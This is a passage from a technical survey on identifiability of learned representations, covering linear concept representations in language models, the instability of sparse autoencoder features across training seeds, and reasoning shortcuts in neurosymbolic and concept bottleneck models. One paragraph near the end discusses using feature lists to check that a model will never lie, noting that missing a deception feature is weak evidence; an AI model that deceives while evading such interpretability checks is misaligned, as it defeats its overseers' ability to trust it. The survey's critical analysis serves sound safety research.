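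In a test on ImageNet photographs, linear classifiers predicted most of the properties that human annotators marked, such as differences in texture or shape, more accurately than chance. Brightness was predictable even from untrained networks. Reizinger and colleagues note that these annotations are probably not the true factors, so the result shows that much information is linearly available but does not show whether the network recovered the process that generated the images.

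### Next-token prediction and concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, address the same question for language models. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic, tense or sentiment, generates both the text so far and the next token. The concepts may cause one another in any pattern, and different concepts may produce the same text. The next token depends on the earlier text only through the concepts, so

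p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x).

Their theorem is that the last-layer representation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of the probability, given the text, of every possible combination of concept values. The representation therefore reflects how likely each combination is, given the text so far. If a text leaves its topic uncertain, the theorem does not promise that the model has settled on the right one.

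The result would explain why linear probes work and why adding a fixed vector to a representation can change one concept in the output, since changing one concept shifts the log-probabilities and A turns that shift into a direction. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theory on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 language model families.

However, the matrix A need not be invertible. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while the representation has a few thousand entries, so very different probability distributions over the concepts could give the same representation. The problem is less severe if the concepts are independent given the text, because the million log-probabilities are then sums built from just twenty pairs of numbers, one pair per concept. But the theorem does not assume this independence. It guarantees only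 that the representation is linear in the log-probabilities, which is much weaker than recovering the concepts up to an invertible linear map.

The approximation also requires that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, while the tokens used in the proof differ very little in what each reveals about the concepts on its own. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a single token usually reflects only a few concepts. But the theorem builds A from these same differences, so making them small shrinks both the approximation error and the term that contains the concepts. The theorem does not show that the error shrinks faster, so the condition may defeat the purpose of the approximation.

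The assumption that earlier text affects what comes next only through the concepts is hard to reconcile with much ordinary writing. When a document repeats a telephone number, the next digit depends on the exact digits that came before. Counting every digit as a concept would preserve the assumption, but the concepts would then no longer be the short list of human-interpretable properties that the theorem is meant to explain.

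## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search trained networks for interpretable features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. An SAE therefore rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that has more directions than x has entries:

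x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ⋯ + f_K d_K.

Each direction dᵢ has length 1, b is a fixed shift, and the coefficients fᵢ, most of which are zero, form the code for x. A direction together with its coefficient is usually called a feature. For Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 entries, the dictionaries in this section contain between 4,096 and 32,768 directions.

The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a shift and sets most of the results to zero. In the original design, a ReLU sets negative values to zero and training penalises the sum of the coefficients (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Both designs train the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise the squared reconstruction error.

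A network's predictions may determine its activations only up to a linear map A, but such a map would turn each dictionary vector dᵢ into Adᵢ and leave an exact code unchanged. It is harder to establish whether a single network's activations determine a unique dictionary and code.

### One activation, several codes

Suppose an SAE has a dictionary of four directions in two dimensions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₄ = (0.6, 0.8). It may use two of them to reconstruct the activation x = (1.4, 1.4). Every pair can reconstruct x exactly.

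| Active directions | Coefficients | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 1.4 and 1.4 | 2.8 |
| d₃ and d₄ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| d₁ and d₄ | 0.35 and 1.75 | 2.1 |
| d₂ and d₃ | 0.35 and 1.75 | 2.1 |
| d₁ and d₃ | −0.47 and 2.33 | not allowed |
| d₂ and d₄ | −0.47 and 2.33 | not allowed |

Ordinary SAEs don't allow negative coefficients, which leaves four codes. All four are equally sparse and give zero error, so the training objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 doesn't distinguish between them. An L1 penalty favours d₃ and d₄, but it would do so even if the network had computed x by adding d₁ and d₂.

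### Conditions for a unique answer

In the example, 1.4d₁ + 1.4d₂ − d₃ − d₄ = 0, so the same activation can be written as either 1.4d₁ + 1.4d₂ or d₃ + d₄. *Decoding by Linear Programming* explains that the same thing happens whenever a few directions with nonzero weights sum to zero. Codes with at most k active directions are therefore unique exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) calls this the spark condition.

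Linearly independent directions can still almost cancel, which matters because real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. The restricted isometry property adds a safety margin. It requires that for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every vector c with at most 2k non-zero entries, where the columns of D are the directions. Every small set of columns must therefore behave roughly like perpendicular vectors of length 1, as *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* puts it in slightly different terms. If two codes both reconstruct x with an error of at most ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart.

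Checking every set of 2k directions is not feasible for a large dictionary. An easier test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. Codes are unique if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.0325, so the test cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active directions, and SAEs of that size often use more. Failing the test does not prove that the codes are ambiguous, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models.

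An SAE must also learn the dictionary, which requires data with varied combinations of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are always active together with varying strengths. The activations then fill part of a plane, and other pairs of directions in that plane may reconstruct them just as well. But if d₁ sometimes occurs with another direction outside the plane instead of d₂, the activations lie in two planes, and the line where the planes meet gives the direction of d₁.

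*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that if K true directions satisfy the spark condition and k are active at a time, a suitable set of k × (K choose k)² codes is enough to determine the directions and the codes up to order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data. The formula gives 940,800 codes for 16 directions with three active, and more than 10¹⁹⁰ for 4,096 directions with 40 active. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues simulated 16 directions in eight dimensions, with three directions active at a time, and TopK SAEs recovered the directions from 50,000 samples with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

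### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the initial weights. They then matched features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

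Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Even so, some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it.

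As with VAEs, changing only the random seed changed the features that sparse autoencoders learned. The differences could mean that several dictionaries fit equally well, which would be a failure of identifiability, or that some runs stopped at worse solutions than others. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the many local optima of the training objective, which is consistent with either explanation.

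Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They measure consistency by matching the directions from two runs and averaging the absolute cosines, a version of the MCC that compares directions instead of activations. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 others. Common features were the most consistent, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest. A language model also rated the explanations of closely matched features as much more similar than those of poorly matched ones.

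The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with many pairs below 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and chose the settings that made each design most consistent. Differences in training may also explain why TopK was among the most consistent designs in Song and colleagues' tests, while Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable.

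Song and colleagues also argue that TopK training encourages the conditions for uniqueness. If the encoder recovers the original code from every activation built from a sparse code, then two different sparse codes cannot produce the same activation, so the spark condition holds. But training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations rather than recovery of the codes. The four-direction dictionary reconstructs x perfectly and still violates the spark condition.

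Dictionary size also affects how closely learned directions match the true ones and how well they agree between runs. In simulations with 80 true directions and an SAE with 160 learned directions, the average cosine was 0.95 between learned and true directions but only 0.77 between runs. Several learned directions could match the same true one, and these matches differed between runs. With 800 true directions and only 80 learned ones, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

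### No natural dictionary size

Nobody knows how many features a real network has, and larger SAEs do more than add features to smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest feature in the 768-feature SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

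Features that resembled existing ones tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. Some resembled several features in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn a feature for each colour and each shape and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one. The larger dictionary gives a sparser code, although colour and shape are the more basic features. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which dictionary is right, because it takes as given both the number of directions and the number that may be active.

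To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the researchers trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. The second SAE split the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the researchers had to choose its size too, so its parts need not be the basic units either.

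Sparsity can also distort a general feature, a problem known as absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word already includes part of the general feature's direction. Using one feature instead of two makes the code sparser, but anyone who relies on the general feature will miss some words that start with S.

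### Unstable features in shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how reliably each feature reappears across SAEs. The SAEs differed only in their initial weights. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and was trained on a billion tokens. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

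The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. Around 52% of features were stable (returning in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (returning in at most 5%). The paper's comparison of these two groups leaves out the remaining 38%.

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They more often responded to surface details such as capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

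The researchers then removed features from the reconstruction to test their importance. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. Even so, removing stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. Most of what the SAE captured was therefore in features that other runs also found.

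Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the unstable features from different runs spanned a similar space. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also explained much of the variation among another's. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often yield different axes for the same region of activation space, much as rotated coordinates describe the same plane.

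They tested this explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty true directions were generic, and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs consistently recovered the first group, but the features they learned for the second reappeared only about 25% of the time. The spark condition would suggest this result, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the shared subspace was large. The unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable feature.

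The SAE's design made a large difference, as the table shows. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
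| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the better TopK model's reconstruction with about a third as many unstable features, but it used more active features. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

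New SAEs can also be built from the features that recur most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the originals. Pooling runs can therefore give a more reproducible dictionary with little loss of accuracy, but it requires training several SAEs first.

### Good reconstruction comes before reproducible features

Reconstruction error does not reliably show whether an SAE has been trained on enough data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. With 5 million, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's. The table shows how many features matched the reference's on Gemma-2-2B under the strict test that Paulo and Belrose used. BatchTopK is a version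 of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between inputs.

| Training activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The second column counts features whose encoder and decoder vectors had the same partner, even if the resemblance was weak, so partners can differ in meaning. In a ReLU SAE, for example, a feature for medical topics was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code. Scores for automatic explanations did not rise consistently with more data either, so neither good reconstruction nor good explanations can replace a direct test of reproducibility.

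The percentages may overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, this is unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from additional data and how much from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of training steps constant, but they also say that they used each activation only once with a fixed batch size, which contradicts the first claim because more data would then require more steps.

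One theorem gives conditions under which a smaller sample should lead to the same features as a larger one. Both training runs must approach the best solution for unlimited data, and that solution must be unique up to the order of the features. More data can help the runs approach that solution but can't make it unique.

### Stable dictionaries, unstable codes

Even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can assign different codes to the same activation, so an analyst would report different active features for the same text. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore calls an SAE nearly identifiable only if independent runs on unlimited data agree on both the dictionary directions and the codes, up to order, sign and a small error.

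Their impossibility theorem uses a dictionary like the one in the first example. It contains k perpendicular directions and two more in the plane of the last two of these. With k = 2, the four directions could be d₁ to d₄. An encoder can use either pair to describe the part of an activation in that plane. For any continuous encoder that uses this part of the dictionary, another gives the same reconstructions but activates different features on some inputs. A stable dictionary and a low reconstruction error are therefore not enough to make the codes stable.

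The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. In the proof, all the dictionary's directions lie in one k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, such a dictionary could reconstruct Pythia's 768-dimensional activations well only if they lay close to a 40-dimensional subspace. The alternative codes may also need negative coefficients, which ordinary SAEs do not allow.

A second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree:

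- Both reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
- The restricted isometry property holds for the features active in any two observed activations, taken together.
- Features occur in varied combinations. For instance, each one must sometimes be the only feature that two activations share.
- For each combination of active features, the coefficients vary enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space.

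Under these conditions, the directions and codes agree up to order and sign, with errors that go to zero as the reconstruction error does. Roughly, the last condition makes each combination of features fill a patch of a k-dimensional subspace. Two accurate SAEs must place these patches in nearly the same positions, and patches that share one feature determine its direction, as the two intersecting planes did earlier. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the last condition after an attempt to check the proof by computer exposed an error in the original version.

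The second condition is weaker than the classical one and easier to estimate because it ignores combinations that never occur. Nelson and colleagues turned it into a training penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together. However, the penalty controls an average over these directions, while the theorem depends on the worst case.

They compared four models, each with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time. The first is a standard TopK SAE. The second, AbsTopK, keeps the 40 largest coefficients in absolute value, so it allows negative ones. The third, iSAE, adds the penalty. The fourth, iSAE-ME, also refines the code in five steps instead of computing it in one. Code overlap is the number of active features that two runs share, divided by the number active in either.

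| Data | Model | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
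| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The most complete model was almost perfectly reproducible on the synthetic data, which were generated from random directions. These data suited the model because they had exactly 40 active features out of 4,096 and both positive and negative coefficients. The standard TopK SAE could not represent negative coefficients directly.

On Pythia, the same model had the lowest reconstruction error, but its dictionary similarity of 0.797 was below the standard SAE's 0.813. AbsTopK, which does not use the new penalty, was the most stable model, and adding the penalty lowered both measures of stability. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for allowing negative coefficients than for the changes inspired by the theorem.

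Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution on real activations, but they say 4,096 features may also be too few. The models leave about 15% to 18% of an activation's squared length unexplained. The theorem is of little help at this level of error because its guarantee becomes tight only as the error approaches zero.

### Does the network use these features?

Agreement between runs is evidence of statistical identifiability but not of structural identifiability. All the runs might learn a feature for blue squares because it makes the code sparser, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. In simulations by Song and colleagues, agreement between runs tracked recovery of the true directions, but the simulated data were sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations may not be.

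Reproducibility rules out some errors. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the features received convincing automatic explanations, but few were stable across seeds. Stable features in the trained model therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned, though not necessarily the units in which it computes.

Interventions test more directly whether a feature affects the network. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature also removes the corresponding concept from the output, whether activating it alone produces that concept, and whether it affects anything else. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested whether each feature's direction pointed towards a coherent group of output tokens, and about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature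 that passed changed the score of its associated token more than removing a feature of similar size that failed in 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model.

This confirms that the selected features affect the output, but the selection made the result likely, because removing a vector that points towards a token's output vector will usually lower that token's score. The effect also does not show that the network uses the feature as a unit, since removing an arbitrary mixture of two features it uses would change the output too.

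Another approach is to change the network so that its features become identifiable. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while pushing the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of the fine-tuned network, and the original may have represented things differently.

Some researchers reply that features need not be unique to be useful. Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE's features as one practical way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. This is reasonable when researchers can test the result directly. If adding a direction reliably makes a model more polite, the direction is useful even if another seed would not have found it. Greater stability also does not guarantee better performance.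 AbsTopK was the most stable model on Pythia, but the standard TopK SAE scored higher (0.381 against 0.330) when Nelson and colleagues tested how well each removed spurious correlations from a classifier.

Song and colleagues accept that exploratory work can rely on a single run, but argue that claims about causes or safety require measuring how stable the features are across runs. This measurement matters most when a claim depends on a feature's absence. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model will never lie. Failing to find a deception feature in one dictionary would be weak evidence that the model will never lie, since training with a different seed or a larger dictionary might produce one.

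## Concepts learned from task labels

A designer can build a network around concepts that people have already named, instead of searching a trained network for features. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use them to predict the species. Labelling the concepts in every image takes a lot of work, so some designers train only on the final labels and rely on the rule connecting concepts to labels to give each concept its intended meaning.

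This can fail even if the rule is correct and the model predicts every label correctly. Suppose each image shows two lamps, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is on. The label is then the exclusive-or of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, each of which should be 1 when its lamp is on. A model that flips both concepts describes every lit lamp as off and every unlit lamp as on. It still predicts every label correctly, because two values differ exactly when their opposites differ. More images would not help, because flipping both concepts leaves the label unchanged in all four states of the lamps.

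### Counting the unintended solutions

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. They study neurosymbolic models, in which a neural network reports the concepts and a fixed logical rule β turns them into a label. Let α be the map from the true concepts g to the reported ones. The model labels its training data perfectly if

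β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs in the data. The number of maps α that meet this condition, minus one for the correct map, is the number of shortcuts. The count assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. It also leaves out models that spread their probability over several answers.

In the lamp example, each label fits two of the four states. For each state, a network that sees the whole image can report either of the two states that fit the label. This gives 2⁴ = 16 solutions that predict every label correctly, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network must read each lamp separately, only two solutions remain, the correct one and the one that flips both lamps. The table gives the corresponding counts for other remedies.

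| Added requirement | Solutions left, whole image | Solutions left, each lamp separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| Different states get different reports | 4 | 2 |
| A second task: are both lamps on? | 4 | 1 |
| One labelled image with both lamps on | 8 | 1 |
| Labels for the first lamp in every image | 1 | 1 |

Penalizing reconstruction error encourages the network to meet the requirement in the second row, but it cannot rule out the double flip, which loses no information. A single labelled image is enough to rule it out if the network reads the lamps separately. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit in the same way.

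Marconato and colleagues tested three neurosymbolic methods on two tasks, finding the parity of three bits and adding two handwritten digits. The training data for both included every combination of concepts. Among models that predicted labels almost perfectly, all of those trained on parity and 83% to 100% of those trained on addition had learned a shortcut. When the network had to read each bit or digit separately, no models learned a shortcut.

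The parity result does not carry over to the two lamps. If one network classifies every bit, its only alternative to the correct classification is to flip them all. This changes the parity of three bits but not of two, so parity labels rule it out only in the three-bit case. In the addition task, two images of the same digit d have the sum 2d, so a shared network must classify each as d.

Reading each digit separately was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In one test, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and none of the 16 mixed even and odd digits. One method's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, was 99.3 for the sums but 0.2 for the digits. No single remedy worked for all three methods. Using some digit labels together with a reconstruction penalty and a term that spreads the answers over all digits raised the digit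 score to 96.2 and 98.5 for two methods, but only to 47.2 for the third. In another test, learning to add and multiply the same digits brought all three methods above 98, whereas learning addition alone left them near zero.

The same problem appears in driving. A model trained on road scenes scored 71.4 for the car's actions and 39.4 for the 21 concepts behind them. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will stop for both, so its decisions look right. Marconato and colleagues point out that the mistake becomes dangerous in an ambulance that uses the same concepts but is allowed to ignore red lights.

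### Checking a rule before training

A designer can search for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the meanings of the concepts as unknowns in a logic puzzle and use a solver to list every assignment that satisfies the rule. They confirm that the exclusive-or task has exactly one shortcut if each symbol keeps a fixed meaning. The task with even and odd digits has 35 shortcuts, or one if every digit name must occur exactly once. For the two driving benchmarks, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. The real number may be smaller, since they gave the solver only a few artificial examples for those tasks.

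In the worst case, deciding whether a rule has any shortcuts is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. But a few labels may be enough to remove them. Removing k shortcuts when there are r possible names takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels. For example, suppose a learner knows that images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do images of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments of the four names fit these facts. Labelling the image of 0 leaves two assignments, and labelling the image of 1 as well leaves only the correct one.

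Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, looked for errors that leave the label correct in models trained on digit arithmetic. All 94 occurred where the product of the digits was zero, because if one digit is 0, the model can misread the other without changing the product. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, all such errors moved to cases containing a 7. Ordinary mistakes explain where the errors occurred but not how many there were, since independent misreadings would have produced about 6.2 per training run and the models made 9.4.

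*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends that models remain uncertain among concepts that the labels cannot distinguish. This is difficult for the many models that predict each concept independently. For an image with label 0, an uncertain model should give "both on" and "both off" a probability of 50% each. If a model that predicts the lamps independently gives each one a 50% chance of being on, it also assigns a total of 50% to the two states with the wrong label. Training therefore pushes it to commit to one answer without evidence for it.

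### When the model also learns the rule

Ordinary concept bottleneck models also learn the rule that maps concepts to labels, which allows many more shortcuts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) count the pairs of maps (α, β) that label the training data correctly. They accept pairs that only reorder or rename the concepts, as long as the rule is adjusted to match, and treat the rest as shortcuts.

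Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits between 0 and 3 is odd, and one network reads both digits. If the rule is known, the network can preserve the parity of every digit or reverse it, with two choices per digit in each case. That gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 solutions, 31 of them shortcuts. If the model also learns the rule, there are 55,296 shortcuts. Most of them merge 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, so the model uses only four of the rule's 16 entries and the other 12 can take any value. (Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 and about 100,000 for digits up to 4, apparently using a different way of counting.)

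They prove that if no deterministic pair is a shortcut, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the intended concepts and rule, up to order and names. The theorem needs the assumptions behind the earlier count and also requires that a model cannot gain by spreading probability over concepts that lead to different labels. Many popular designs meet this additional requirement.

The experiments largely agreed with the theory. Most models learned good concepts when they had to predict the sum of two digits, a task without shortcuts. When they had to predict only whether the sum was odd or even, they scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on the labels but never above 0.49 on the concepts. Reconstruction penalties and similar remedies did not improve the concepts. Contrastive learning made the models merge fewer digits but did not give the digits their intended meanings.

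Another test left out every pair with an even first digit and an odd second digit. A model can label the remaining pairs correctly by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, but this rule fails on the missing pairs. Without concept labels, the F1 score fell from 0.99 on familiar pairs to 0.01 on the missing ones. With every concept labelled, it still fell from 0.97 to 0.40, because the model had learned the wrong rule. The score stayed at 0.97 only when the concepts were labelled and the rule was trained on the true concepts.

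### Extracting concepts after training

An analyst may also want to find concepts in a network whose designers never specified any. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the network's representation e is an invertible linear function of the true concepts, e = Dz. The analyst then needs a matrix M such that each entry of Me is a single concept, up to scale. The theory thus takes the conclusion of the linear results for trained networks as its starting assumption, and it offers no guarantee if the network encodes the concepts nonlinearly.

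Linear ICA finds M under its usual conditions. PCA can also find it if the concepts are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions of the representation. Both methods can fail when the concepts are correlated, as darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are in photographs.

For correlated concepts, Leemann and colleagues use a stricter criterion, disjoint mechanisms, which requires small changes in different concepts to alter different pixels. The analyst looks for an M that makes each coordinate of Me sensitive to a separate set of pixels. The proof puts no condition on the distribution of the concepts, but it requires the network to be insensitive to changes to the image that no concept could cause.

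Their other criterion requires effects to be perpendicular, as in independent mechanism analysis. Rotations remain possible when the effects are equally strong, so their relative strength must differ between at least two images. For example, if the strengths are 1 and 1 in one image and 1 and 2 in another, a 45-degree rotation keeps the effects perpendicular in the first image but not in the second.

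Leemann and colleagues tested these methods on Shapes3D with pairs of correlated factors. The disjointness criterion gave the best DCI score in 11 of 12 combinations of VAE and factor pair. For a β-VAE with correlated floor and background colours, it raised the score from 0.497 to 0.641, compared with 0.574 for ICA. For a classifier, the scores depended heavily on choosing the right assumption. Without correlations, ICA scored 0.652 and the disjointness criterion 0.369. With the strongest correlation, ICA scored 0.409 and the disjointness criterion 0.435, so neither method recovered the concepts well.

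### Recovering only the chosen concepts

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) identify only the concepts of interest and let the rest of the representation remain mixed. The learner receives one ordinary data set and several others filtered by concept, such as images of dark red objects. Filtering is not an intervention, because selecting red objects also raises the proportion of apples, and the theory allows for this.

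Let c(x) be the redness of an image x. The theorem assumes that the filter for a target value b keeps images with a probability proportional to

exp(−(b − c(x))²/2σ²).

Take two collections filtered for different values, b₁ and b₂. Their log-odds for an image x are

(b₁ − b₂) c(x)/σ² + a constant.

As in time-contrastive learning, the unknown terms cancel, leaving redness, up to scale and shift. A classifier that learned to tell the two collections apart perfectly would therefore recover the concept, however complicated the images are.

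Typically, n + 2 data sets, including the unfiltered one, are enough to recover n concepts. Five concepts require seven data sets even if the full representation has 1,000 dimensions, whereas Rajendran and colleagues estimate that recovering the full representation would require about 1,000 data sets. The target values must vary, and for any two concepts, each must appear in some filter without the other. The learner does not have to know which concepts each filter used. But if the person who collects "dark red" images also prefers sharp ones, the log-odds will mix redness with sharpness.

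In simulations, the method recovered two concepts out of three dimensions with an MCC of at least 0.96, and four out of eight with an MCC of 0.87. Rajendran and colleagues also used the theory to motivate a way to make the language model LLaMA more truthful by changing its activations. Accuracy on a test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%. An existing method reached 28.8% and disturbed the model's other predictions less. This experiment is weak evidence for the theorem because it assumed that LLaMA already represents truth as a direction.

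*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives a general way to prove identifiability results. One lists the transformations of the concepts that the assumed distributions allow and those that the assumed mixing functions allow. The concepts can then be recovered up to the transformations on both lists. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) extends this approach to concepts whose distribution depends on observed attributes. For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) guarantees recovery only up to linear mixtures of concepts and describes finding individual concepts as substantially harder.

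### What concept labels leave open

Labeling every concept rules out the double flip, because the labels fix which value means "on". But a coordinate can still carry other information. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.9 for crows and 0.8 for blackbirds. Both round to the correct answer, but the exact values also distinguish the two species. This is called leakage. An accurate linear probe has the same limitation, since it shows that a concept is present but doesn't rule out other information.

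*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label, or about another concept, than its true value does. One design scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the label.

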